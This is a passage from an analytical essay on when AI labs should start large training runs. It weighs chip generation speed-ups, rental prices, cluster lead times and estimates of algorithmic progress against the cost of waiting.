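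The run lengths that became public in 2026 are shorter still. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes pretraining a base model from scratch on 30 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, using about 8,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. Microsoft doesn't state how long this took, but it reports that 10% of the run's duration, or 51 hours, was overhead rather than productive training. The whole pretraining run therefore lasted about 510 hours, or three weeks. Arcee AI's 33-day run is the other example from 2026.

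Neither model is a flagship on the scale of Grok 4. Microsoft's pretraining run used roughly 6×10^24 FLOP, assuming the usual six operations per token for each active parameter. That is about an eighth of the compute in the $100 million example, though the estimate excludes mid-training and reinforcement learning, which took additional time. Still, Microsoft could presumably have trained a larger model by using the same cluster for three months, but chose not to.

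Hardware failures don't seem to be why Microsoft's run stopped after three weeks, since Microsoft spent only 6.5 hours of it repeating work after a failure. In 2022, though, Sevilla and colleagues listed breakdowns among the reasons to expect short runs. They cited a logbook in which Meta's engineers reported that they couldn't train on 128 machines for more than a day or two without a failure that someone had to fix by hand.

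A more likely reason for runs to stay short is that labs now have so many chips. An Epoch researcher told Transformer that a run of 10^27 FLOP, twice the size of Grok 4, would need at least 200,000 GPUs. On 200,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, that run would take about five and a half months. Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre Epoch AI knows of, now has the computing capacity of 1.5 million H100s. If a lab could use all of it at the same utilisation, the run would take about three weeks.

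Faster progress in methods would also favour shorter runs, since doubling g halves the best length. In *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought considered what would happen if AI systems took over AI research and sped it up greatly. It put the length of a leading training run at about three months, and expected labs to use some of each efficiency improvement to finish sooner, by training an equally capable model with half the compute in half the time. In one of its scenarios, methods become twice as efficient every month. At that rate, the best length for a run with a fixed deadline would be about six weeks.

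## Is it worth waiting for the next chips?

Chips improve in spurts, rather than steadily as the smooth curve assumes. Epoch AI measured 49% yearly growth in performance per dollar from 2023 to 2025 (90% confidence interval 36% to 66%), but growth was only about 6% a year until the middle of 2024. After that, performance per dollar roughly doubled each year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. So when a lab schedules a run, it matters when a particular chip will arrive and how much faster it will be.

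The rule for sudden jumps covers this case. If a run would take N months on today's chips, a lab that waits w months for chips k times as fast finishes after w + N/k months, so waiting pays only if

w < N × (1 − 1/k)

If new chips would halve the time a three-month run takes, waiting for them gets the run done sooner only if they arrive within six weeks. However fast the new chips are, a lab should never wait longer for them than the run would take on its current chips, because by then the run would already have finished.

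### How much faster is each generation?

The best public measurements come from MLPerf Training, a set of tests run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Each test measures how long a system takes to train a standard model to a fixed level of quality. Recent rounds cover three Nvidia generations: Hopper, which includes the H100; Blackwell, which includes the GB200 and the improved GB300; and Rubin, which went into production in 2026.

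In the November 2025 MLPerf round, GB300s pretrained Meta's Llama 3.1 405B more than four times as fast as Hopper chips, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Sweeps MLPerf Training*. In June 2026, NVIDIA's *Fastest, Largest, Strongest* put the GB300's advantage over the GB200 at up to 1.6×. Rubin first appeared in November 2026. NVIDIA (2026) reports that 1,024 Rubin chips finished the test based on DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese open model, in 4.14 minutes, while the same number of GB300s took 8.03 minutes. The gain was smaller on the six other tests. The cloud company CoreWeave found that Rubin's gain over its own GB200 systems was 2.7× on DeepSeek-V3 and 1.9× on a small Llama model.

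| Change of chip | Test | Speed-up per chip | Longest worthwhile wait before a 3-month run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper to GB300 | Llama 3.1 405B | 4× | 2.3 months |
| GB200 to GB300 | Best result | 1.6× | 1.1 months |
| GB200 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 2.7× | 1.9 months |
| GB300 to Rubin | DeepSeek-V3 | 1.9× | 1.5 months |
| GB300 to Rubin | Six other tests | 1.4× to 1.6× | 0.9 to 1.1 months |

These speed-ups are probably a little higher than a real run would get. The tests last minutes, so they provide little evidence about breakdowns over several months, and Nvidia's engineers tune each entry carefully.

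Software tuning also makes a lab's existing chips faster while it waits. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* found that better software had sped up Nvidia's existing hardware by 20% to 85%, depending on the model. For example, 8,192 GB300s completed the DeepSeek-V3 test in 2.02 minutes in June and 1.53 minutes in November. A lab that already had GB300s could get much of that improvement by updating its software.

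New chips also cost more, which matters to a lab with a fixed budget. Epoch AI puts the GB300's peak performance per dollar at 2.3 times the H100's. Given the two chips' peak speeds, that implies a GB300 costs about $42,000, compared with $26,000 for an H100. A chip that trains four times as fast for 1.6 times the price provides about 2.5 times as much training per dollar, so the longest worthwhile wait falls from 2.3 months to 1.8.

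### Rubin as a test case

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented Rubin in January 2026. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), the first production shipments fell in the quarter that ended on 25 October. A lab that postponed a three-month run in January to use Rubin would have waited at least six months. Even if Rubin doubled the run's speed, it would have saved only six weeks, about a quarter of that minimum wait. The lab would have done better to train on Blackwell at once, and could have finished two three-month runs before the first Rubin chips arrived.

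Economists have studied the related problem of when a firm should buy a new machine if it expects a better one to follow. In *Technological Expectations and Adoption of Improved Technology* (1984), Balcer and Lippman showed that a firm should upgrade once its equipment lags the best available by a certain threshold. The threshold is higher if the firm expects faster progress, so it keeps its old equipment for longer. If the expected improvement doesn't appear, the firm may buy a machine it had earlier decided to skip.

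On this theory, announcing Rubin should have led some buyers to delay buying Blackwell, but Nvidia's sales show little sign of that. Rubin accounted for nearly $20 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre sales in the October quarter. The other $88 billion or so roughly matched total data-centre sales in the previous quarter. Chips were scarce, and a company that waited would have given up whatever it could earn from a Blackwell chip in the meantime. The theory allows for this, since buyers have to weigh that lost profit against the value of a better chip later.

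Once Rubin was in full production, supply was less of an obstacle to a mid-sized run. By December, Nvidia was making more than 1,000 Rubin racks of 72 chips each per month, according to MarketBeat's *NVIDIA Unveils AI Agent Servers and SpaceX Orbital Computing Platform at GTC*. If the gains from Hopper to GB300 and from GB300 to Rubin multiply, a Rubin chip does the work of about eight H100s. The 20,000 H100s in the $100 million example could then be replaced by 35 Rubin racks, about one day's production. A flagship run might need ten times as many, and the lab would compete with every other large buyer for them.

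### Starting now and moving the run

The comparison so far assumes that a lab has to finish a run on the chips it started with. Suppose instead that it starts now, saves a checkpoint when the new chips arrive after w months, and resumes on them. At that point N − w months of work on the old chips remain, and the new chips do it k times as fast. The run finishes after

w + (N − w)/k

This is w/k months sooner than if the lab had waited, because the lab has already done part of the job when the new chips arrive. Moving also finishes the run sooner than staying on the old chips, as long as the new ones arrive before the run ends. So if moving causes no delay, a lab that wants to finish a particular run as early as possible has no reason to wait for hardware.

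The table shows the three choices for a three-month run when the new chips are twice as fast. The last column gives the longest interruption for which moving to the new chips is still the quickest choice.

| New chips arrive after | Stay on old chips | Wait, then start | Start, then move | Longest acceptable interruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 months | 3.0 months | 2.0 months | 1.75 months | 8 days |
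| 1 month | 3.0 months | 2.5 months | 2.0 months | 15 days |
| 1.5 months | 3.0 months | 3.0 months | 2.25 months | 23 days |
| 2 months | 3.0 months | 3.5 months | 2.5 months | 15 days |

Moving beats waiting only if the interruption is shorter than w/k, and it beats staying only if the interruption is shorter than (N − w)(1 − 1/k). The longest acceptable interruption occurs where these two limits are equal, which is when w is N(1 − 1/k) and waiting and staying would finish together. Its length is then N × (1/k) × (1 − 1/k), which reaches its maximum of N/4 when k is 2. Moving is therefore never the quickest choice if it sets a three-month run back by more than about 23 days, however fast the new chips are and whenever they arrive.

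Waiting leaves the old chips free for other work until the new ones arrive. A lab that starts immediately gives that up, but it needs the new chips for w/k fewer months. The total computation is the same, but the lab does some of it earlier on older chips. Those chips use more electricity for the same work, though electricity is a small part of the cost.

### Why moving isn't free

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so engineers split the model and the work of training it across thousands of chips, in a way that suits the machine. An H100 server links eight chips closely, while a GB200 or GB300 rack links 72. CoreWeave tailored the split to the rack's layout for its GB300 entry in June 2026. A lab that moved a run from H100s to GB300s would have to rearrange the checkpoint, retune the communication between chips and check that the model was still learning as before. If it kept the old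 split to save time, it might get much less than the benchmark speed-up.

Part of each generation's gain comes from storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits. NVIDIA says 4-bit arithmetic is twice as fast as 8-bit arithmetic on Blackwell and three times as fast on Blackwell Ultra, the version used in the GB300. The H100 has no hardware for 4-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* describes a 2.7-fold gain on the large Llama test from using twice as many Blackwell chips and switching to a 4-bit format, which works out to about 1.35× per chip.

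A run that began on H100s in 8-bit or 16-bit arithmetic could keep its format after moving to the new chips, but it would lose some of the speed-up. It could also switch to the 4-bit format partway through. Lower precision introduces rounding errors, so a lab would want to test the switch on a copy of the model before risking a $100 million run. Nvidia has pretrained its Nemotron 3 Ultra model in the 4-bit format, so the format works at scale, but starting a model in it is easier than converting one that is half trained.

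The lab also chose the model's size and shape to suit the old machines, and a checkpoint fixes most of those choices. Moving the run to chips twice as fast would finish the same model sooner, but starting over on them could produce a larger, better model in the time originally planned. A lab that mainly wants the larger model will put less value on the weeks saved by moving the run.

These are reasons to expect that moving to new chips would delay a run, but they don't show by how many days. The most relevant report is still the secondhand claim that a change of hardware lengthened GPT-4's training run. A lab can also keep its old chips when it adds a new cluster. Colossus 2 combines 110,000 GB200s with 440,000 GB300s, according to Hardwareluxx, though that doesn't establish that any single training run has used both.

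### The first chips off the line

New hardware is also less reliable. Glenn Lockwood, who worked on the design of Microsoft's largest training clusters, recalls in *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all* (2026) that the largest runs used chips that had never been in production, surrounded by new processors, network cards and packaging. Rare faults that had escaped testing appeared once training began at scale. Some produced error messages that no one had seen before, so automatic recovery didn't help and specialists had to watch the run day and night.

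Lockwood gives no failure rates, and engineers who have been through one very difficult run may remember it as worse than average. Still, even moderate losses matter. If chips with twice the speed lose 20% of their time to faults that the old ones wouldn't have had, they are only 1.6 times as fast. The longest worthwhile wait before a three-month run then falls from 1.5 months to 1.1. A lab could let other customers find the early faults, but that adds to w.

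### Rental prices in 2026

A lab that rents chips cares about the price on the day it starts, and prices rose for most of 2026. By October, rents had risen since January by 160% for the H200, a Hopper chip with more memory than the H100, and by 120% for the B200, a Blackwell chip, according to Andreessen Horowitz figures reported by Asianet Newsable. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more than it had in January. To offset a 120% increase, a lab that waited would have had to finish its run with less than half as many chip-hours. Rubin's advantage over the GB300 wouldn't have been enough, even on DeepSeek-V3.

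Other measures show smaller increases. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites the data firm Silicon Data, which put the B200's rental price at just under $5 an hour in January and $5.50 to $5.80 in August, a rise of roughly 10% to 20%. In the same data, the H100 rose from just under $2 to nearly $3. The measures differ partly because they count different things. In mid-October, an index of H100 transactions stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Rates also differ depending on when contracts were signed. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said that customers renewing multiyear Hopper rentals had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate.

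Comparing prices from a single company avoids the problem of mixing sources. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that on 1 October the cloud provider Nebius raised its on-demand price for an H100 from $3.85 an hour to $4.50, and for a B300 from $7.85 to $9.50. The B300 has the same kind of processor as the GB300. At the new prices it costs 2.1 times as much as an H100, so if it trains four times as fast, it does nearly twice as much work per dollar. A lab still using H100s could have had that saving in September, when the B300 was cheaper. Even if waiting for the next chip isn't worthwhile, switching to the best one already on the market can be a very good idea.

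The market turned in November, when contract prices for B300s and GB300s fell 10% from the month before, according to SemiAnalysis findings reported in IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden excess of supply. Elon Musk said that SpaceX was seeing lower prices only for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips, or where network speed mattered little, and that prices for large, well-connected blocks were still rising significantly. A flagship run needs a large, well-connected block, so the fall may help small labs more than large ones. One month is too little to plan around, but if prices kept falling 10% a month, renters would have another reason to wait.

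### Waiting for a larger cluster

Labs also wait for new data centers to be built. A larger cluster of the same chips shortens a run without changing the number of chip-hours it needs, whereas faster chips reduce that number. Waiting for a larger cluster can be mistaken for waiting for better chips because a new cluster usually contains the latest generation.

The 10^27 FLOP run discussed earlier would take 11 months on 100,000 H100s at 35% utilisation, and a little over two months on 500,000. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, it would cost about $2 billion either way. By the step rule with k = 5, the lab should be willing to wait almost nine months for the larger cluster to open. That is far longer than any wait a faster chip could justify before a three-month run, because this run would take so long on the lab's current cluster.

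If the large cluster opens in four months, a lab that waits for it finishes training after 6.2 months, while one that starts now on the small cluster and moves later finishes after 5.4. Four months of work on the small cluster therefore saves only about 24 days. The lab might prefer to spend those four months training a smaller model that it can release, and then train the large model from scratch on the large cluster.

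The time a lab has to plan ahead depends on how much computing it wants. Epoch AI gives these rough estimates:

| What the lab needs | Investment | Time from plan to use |
|---|---|---|
| Rented chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Purchased chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| A new data centre | About $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| A very large data centre or power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
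| A new advanced chip factory | About $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

On average, each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year, though some projects are faster and others slower. xAI took 122 days to build the Colossus cluster it needed to train Grok 3, while Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to take four to five years. Nvidia now sells groups of seven Rubin racks wired and tested at the factory, and says they can cut installation from about six months to 14 days at a prepared site. That speeds up only the last step, after the site and its power supply are ready.

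Because lead times are this long, a lab mostly chooses its hardware when it orders chips or signs for a site, long before the run. By the time the researchers are ready to train, they may only be able to choose between the cluster they have and one with a known opening date. OpenAI planned GPT-4.5 around a new cluster that it knew was coming.

Ordering so far ahead also carries the risk that training methods will change before the hardware is ready. Lockwood points out that Microsoft bought the land for its Fairwater site in Wisconsin in mid-2023, soon after GPT-4 came out, and will complete the site in 2026. In his view, better methods have since made such clusters unnecessary for training. He examined a couple of dozen recent production runs and found developers training moderately sized models for hours or days, instead of very large ones for months. However, his employer, VAST, is a data-storage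 company whose customers may not resemble the leading labs, and Musk said in December that he wanted to train on all of Colossus 2 that SpaceX hadn't rented out. Still, if Lockwood is right that runs are getting shorter, hardware matters even less to timing, since nobody should wait more than a few days to start a run that lasts a few days.

### Enough memory to serve the model

A lab may also hold back a very large model because it couldn't afford to run it for customers. A model's parameters must fit in the memory of the chips that answer each query, and those chips have to exchange data constantly. An H100 server has eight closely linked chips with 80 gigabytes each, or 640 gigabytes total. At one byte per parameter, it can hold a model of at most 640 billion parameters, minus the space needed for users' conversations. A GB300 rack links 72 chips with 279 gigabytes each, for a total of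 about 20 terabytes, 31 times as much as the H100 server.

Lockwood uses GPT-4.5 as an example of a model too big for the hardware of its day. It launched at 15 times GPT-4o's price per token, and OpenAI began withdrawing it two months later. He estimates that each copy of GPT-4.5 needed about 120 chips, assuming that GPT-4o fitted on one eight-chip server and that OpenAI earned similar margins on both models. This is only a guess. A group of 120 chips can also serve more users at once than a group of eight, so the price per token needn't rise in proportion to the number of chips. DeepSeek served its V3 model on groups of 320 chips spread over 40 servers and still charged very little, so engineering can evidently get around the memory limit, at least for a model of that design.

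New chips seem to help more with serving than with training. *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts* (Koparkar, 2026) reports that Rubin produced more than ten times as much output per watt as the GB300 when serving Kimi K3, a large open model, at the same response speed. Some of the gap is probably due to how Nvidia set up the systems, since the Rubin system was handling 1,024 queries at once and the GB300 system only 48. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* shows the same pattern across the industry, with the capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

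This gives a lab a reason to time the end of a run, which may not delay the start by much. If enough Rubin racks to serve a very large model will be ready in June, the lab can start a three-month run in March on whatever chips it has, provided they are fast enough to train the model. The first few racks of a new generation could also do part of the training, since training a model takes far fewer racks than serving it to hundreds of millions of people.

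## Is it worth waiting for better training methods?

Most of the progress in the waiting formula comes from better training methods, and the rate at which they improve has to be estimated. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, modelled whether AI research could speed itself up and found that estimates of this progress differ by an order of magnitude, more than for any other input. A lab deciding whether to postpone pretraining also needs to know how much a year's delay would gain from improvements that it couldn't add to a run already under way, which is a narrower quantity than most published estimates measure.

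### How researchers measure the progress

If a new method reaches the same score with half the compute, researchers call that a compute-equivalent gain of 2×. The usual figure for all methods together, about 3× a year, goes back to Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected 231 models from 2012 to 2023 with known scores for predicting standard samples of text. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error from its number of parameters N and its amount of training data D:

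error = A/N^α + B/D^β

They then let N and D count for more each year, as though later models were larger and had more data than they did, and looked for the growth rates that best fitted the scores. The compute needed for a given score halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), a 2.7× improvement each year. In the published version, Ho and colleagues give a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, or 64× to 1.5× a year. With chips improving 1.35× a year, those extremes would put the threshold for waiting between 2.7 months and almost 18 months.

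The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the same range as Epoch AI but bases that range on a single 2024 study, so it adds little independent support.

The equation assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given time, but they don't, and the labs with the most compute may also have the best methods. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction, and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower. Anson Ho, writing later for Epoch AI, concedes that the objection may be devastating.

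A simpler approach is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has used to reach it. The higher estimates that Epoch AI collected, between 6× and 20× a year, rely at least partly on this approach. This method can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. At that rate, progress over a year would be more than 200-million-fold.

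These higher rates mostly describe labs catching up with a level that someone else has already reached. A follower can use distillation, which means training a small model on the output of a larger one, called the teacher. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with about 3% of the compute, not counting the compute used to train the teacher. A lab at the frontier has no better model to copy, so it can't expect the same gain from waiting, though a follower might if a rival releases a suitable teacher in the meantime. Even these rates are well below the roughly 40× a year that would justify delaying a three-month run.

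### Progress that comes with scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had produced the gains. They compared the Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, with the LSTM, which it replaced. They also removed other common improvements from a small Transformer to measure their effects. Multiplying the individual gains predicted a combined gain of 21.7×, but the actual figure was only 7.9× because the improvements overlapped.

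They then trained both designs at several sizes, and the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. It needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the compute budgets of notable models in 2023, they estimated total progress since 2012 at 3,360×, or about 2.1× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that came from the switch to the Transformer and a 2022 correction to how labs divide compute between model size and data, both of which help more at larger scales.

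Labs already have both of those improvements. If a lab trains a much larger model next year with today's methods, the new model will look more efficient than this year's when compared with an LSTM, but only because of the larger budget. The lab could get the same gain by spending that money now. Gundlach and colleagues describe a series of ever-larger models whose efficiency improves 63% a year relative to LSTMs and not at all relative to an ordinary Transformer. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts their evidence that the standard model, in which methods simply improve with time, is wrong.

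The waiting formula uses the rate of progress at fixed compute, which appears to be lower. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* uses an earlier version of the Gundlach paper, which implied a 155-fold gain for models trained with 10^18 FLOP. Spread over 2017 to 2025, that gain is about 1.9× a year. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, a follow-up by one of the Gundlach paper's researchers, spreads the same gain over 2012 to 2023 and gets 1.58× a year. Most of the gain still comes from the one-time switch to the Transformer.

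The follow-up also examines the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small model to a set error as fast as possible, with the model size and data fixed. It finds gains of about 1.6× a year from 2019 to 2026. Some of the winning tricks probably wouldn't work on large models.

All of this evidence comes from very small models. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results must be extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude to reach 2023 compute budgets. Gundlach and colleagues also counted mixture-of-experts, a design that uses only part of the model for each token, as a constant 2× gain. Forethought cites two other studies that estimated the gain at 7× and 20× and found that it grows with scale.

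### What compute explains at the frontier

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) compared the scores of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. It used a regression to divide each score among training compute, release period, developer and an unexplained remainder. For the best models, compute explained 80–90% of performance.

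Improvements in methods shared by the whole field still cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between the first period and the last. Measured between the midpoints of the two periods, that is roughly 3.5× a year, a little faster than Ho's estimate. Compute contributed more because it grew nearly 5,000-fold between Llama 2 70B and GPT-4.5, the top models of the two periods.

That growth figure looks much too high. By the study's formula, Llama 2 70B took about 8×10^23 FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4×10^27, roughly 65 times Epoch AI's estimate. If Epoch AI's estimate is right, compute grew about 80-fold and its share of the improvement would be smaller, though it could still be the largest single cause. Ho and colleagues, who studied older models with a different test, attributed 60–95% of the gains to compute.

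The study's finding about individual developers is more useful for timing. After accounting for compute, release period and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th, a gap equal to about three years of shared progress. Some of this gap must come from distillation, specialised fine-tuning and errors in the compute figures. Even so, a lab can probably gain more by choosing well among the training methods it already knows than by waiting a few months for the field to improve.

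### How much of it is data?

Millidge (2025), in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 performs vastly better than Llama 2 despite having nearly the same architecture and training set-up, and credits Qwen3's larger and better-targeted datasets. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested this by pairing seven public model recipes from 2019 to 2025 with seven public datasets from the same years. Over the six years, newer recipes reduced the compute needed by 3.7× (1.24× a year), and newer data reduced it by 12× (1.51× a year). Together they reduced it by about 15× (1.57× a year), well below the 44× that multiplying the two gains would give.

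The largest of these runs used 10^19 FLOP, about a five-millionth of the $100 million example. Patel and Han kept the tokeniser the same throughout and didn't test synthetic data. They also think better recipes helped mainly by making very large runs possible, which a small experiment can't show. Data quality may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from worse text.

*Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* disputes the emphasis on data. People who reproduced GPT-2 on newer datasets needed far fewer tokens, but OpenAI had apparently trained on its small dataset about ten times, which is inefficient. The post guesses that with datasets of equal size, better quality saved only 2× to 4× over the period.

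Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, roughly breaks down the fall in the cost of training a model comparable to GPT-2. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Seven years later, Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that 6× came from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from software tuned to the hardware and 8× from data, though these are guesses chosen to fit the total. If they are right, better learning algorithms cut the cost by a factor of about 1.26 a year, or 1.7 with data included.

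Byrnes also suspects that some insiders' estimates of progress, such as Dario Amodei's figure of about 4× a year, count the same gain twice. Suppose a lab buys more chips, its utilisation falls from 60% to 40%, and engineers bring it back to 60%. They might call that a 1.5× improvement in methods, although they have only recovered computing power already counted in the chip purchase. The same can happen when engineers adapt a model to a new chip's low-precision arithmetic. The waiting formula adds the growth rates of chips and methods, so double-counting makes the threshold too short.

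### When can a lab adopt an improvement?

An improvement is a reason to postpone pretraining only if the lab can't add it later.

| When the lab can adopt it | Examples | Reason to postpone pretraining? |
|---|---|---|
| Only at the start | Architecture, tokeniser, early data mix | Yes |
| During the run or in mid-training | Better data for later stages, longer context, faster software | Mostly no |
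| In post-training | Reinforcement learning, reasoning, tool use | No |

The architecture determines what the model's parameters do, so changing it substantially can make much of the earlier training useless. Changing the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, can have the same effect, because the model has learned what those particular tokens mean. A lab can change the data at any time, but it can't recover the compute it has already used to train on worse data.

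A lab can add some valuable improvements late in training. According to *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, one technique lengthens the text a model can handle from about 4,000 tokens to 128,000 in just 2,000 steps of further training. A lab has no reason to delay a run for such improvements, just as it has no reason to wait for new chips if it can move the run to them later at little cost.

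Post-training has recently produced some of the largest gains. Epoch AI estimates that the first reasoning models improved scores on some science and mathematics tests as much as roughly ten times more training compute would have, though they cost more to use. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* compares that gain to the one from the Transformer. OpenAI probably built those models on GPT-4o, which already existed, so postponing pretraining to wait for the gain would have been a mistake.

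The base model still limits what post-training can do. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) notes that a skill missing after pretraining can be hard to add later, and Forethought cites work in which performance under reinforcement learning levelled off much lower for small models than for large ones. Better post-training may therefore increase the value of a new base model, which would be a reason to start pretraining sooner.

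### The threshold recalculated

None of these studies measures the three groups separately. Patel and Han come closest, but they trained every model from scratch, so they can't tell how much of the gain from better data a lab would keep if it switched datasets halfway through training. Their figures suggest that improvements a lab has to adopt at the start of training are worth about 1.2× to 1.6× a year. The true rate could be higher at the frontier, where labs have secret methods and better designs may help more.

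Take 1.5× a year as a working guess, which is a little over a third of the usual 3× on a logarithmic scale. With chips at 1.35×,

g = ln 1.5 + ln 1.35 = 0.41 + 0.30 = 0.71

and 1/g is 1.42 years, or 17 months, twice the earlier threshold. The table shows the result for other rates.

| Yearly gain from methods | Where the rate comes from | Threshold, 1/g |
|---|---|---|
| 1.24× | Patel and Han, recipes only | 23 months |
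| 1.5× | Working guess for start-only improvements | 17 months |
| 1.57× | Patel and Han, recipes and data | 16 months |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues, including gains from scale | 12 months |
| 3× | The usual estimate, from Ho and colleagues | 8.6 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess, including post-training | 4.6 months |

If training methods improve by 1.5× a year instead of 3×, labs have less reason to wait. A 12-month run should start immediately rather than after almost three months. A 24-month run should still wait 5.9 months, but it would finish only about five weeks sooner, compared with more than six months sooner at 3×. Delaying a three-month, $100 million run by three months would save about $16 million instead of $30 million. If a lab can also move a run to new chips at no cost, waiting makes the run finish sooner only if it would otherwise take more than 30 months.

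A lower rate also makes short runs harder to explain. With a fixed deadline, a three-month run would get only 40% of the maximum effective compute, down from 67%, so the drawbacks of long runs that the formula leaves out would have to matter even more.

### Waiting for one big improvement

Gundlach and colleagues think that progress comes in bursts, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. A lab might therefore want to wait for a particular improvement. Amodei, whom Byrnes quotes, says that frontier companies regularly find gains of about 1.2×, sometimes about 2× and occasionally about 10×. By the rule for sudden jumps, a 1.2× gain would justify delaying a three-month run by at most 15 days, a 2× gain by six weeks and a 10× gain by 2.7 months. But a research idea, unlike a chip, has no shipping date, so a lab can rarely be confident of getting one that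 soon unless its researchers have nearly finished the work.

In April 2026 Meta reported that, after spending nine months rebuilding its architecture, optimisation and data, it could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. Meta estimated the saving by extrapolating from a series of small models, and part of it was probably catching up with methods that rivals already used. If the gain was exactly tenfold, waiting nine months for it would save time only if the training run would have taken more than ten months with the old methods. Training a much more capable model than Maverick might well take that long. If another model of Maverick's level would have taken less time, Meta would have finished it sooner by starting immediately with the old methods.

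## What does a lab learn by testing before it commits?

Meta spent its nine months on research, which also requires chips. A lab that delays a large training run can test ideas on smaller models and commit its cluster once it has some evidence that the training recipe works. Outside estimates for a few companies indicate that this preparation uses more compute than the final training runs.

### How much compute goes to final runs?

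Denain and Wu compared OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai.

| Company | Spending period | Research compute | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax and Z.ai listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026 and had to publish what they spent on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated the FLOP behind each model the two companies released and converted the total to dollars with the cost equation. They compared this estimate with spending from one quarter earlier, because a lab pays for training some months before it releases the model.

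The OpenAI figure comes from an earlier Epoch AI estimate based on documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a forecast. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, so it counted $2 billion of research compute in 2024. If OpenAI spread the cost over three years, the share for final runs would be about 8%. If the $1 billion was the full amount, the share would be 12%.

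The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, though that is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo. Z.ai's reported spending covers only compute it bought from other companies, so its true share may be smaller than 12.3%.

These figures are all shares of money. Chips are less busy during experiments than during final runs, because jobs fail and the chips sit idle while researchers find out why. Final runs therefore account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money. For example, if OpenAI's final runs achieved 35% utilisation and everything else 20%, the 9.6% of the money spent on final runs would have bought about 16% of the FLOP. Some of the remaining money went to things other than testing, such as synthetic data (training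 text that a model writes) and models that the companies never released.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) points out that MiniMax and Z.ai both still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so copying the leaders hasn't saved them that cost. A company that can copy what already works should still need fewer experiments. MiniMax's higher share of spending on final runs fits that idea, but Z.ai's share doesn't.

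The 2026 US stock market filings cover much larger budgets, but the published figures don't separate final runs from experiments. According to Tom's Hardware, at least $5.93 billion of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. For final runs to make up half of that, they would have had to cost about $3 billion in six months, or six times the cost of Grok 4. That seems unlikely, though the filing doesn't rule it out.

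Epoch AI used press reports to estimate that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research compute and $2.7 billion on compute for serving customers in 2025. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes a Wall Street Journal report that the company spent $7.3 billion on computing capacity that year, so Epoch's total was about right. The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses* reports that SpaceX's AI division lost $6.36 billion in 2025, but that filing is less useful because a loss also depends on revenue, staff and much else besides compute.

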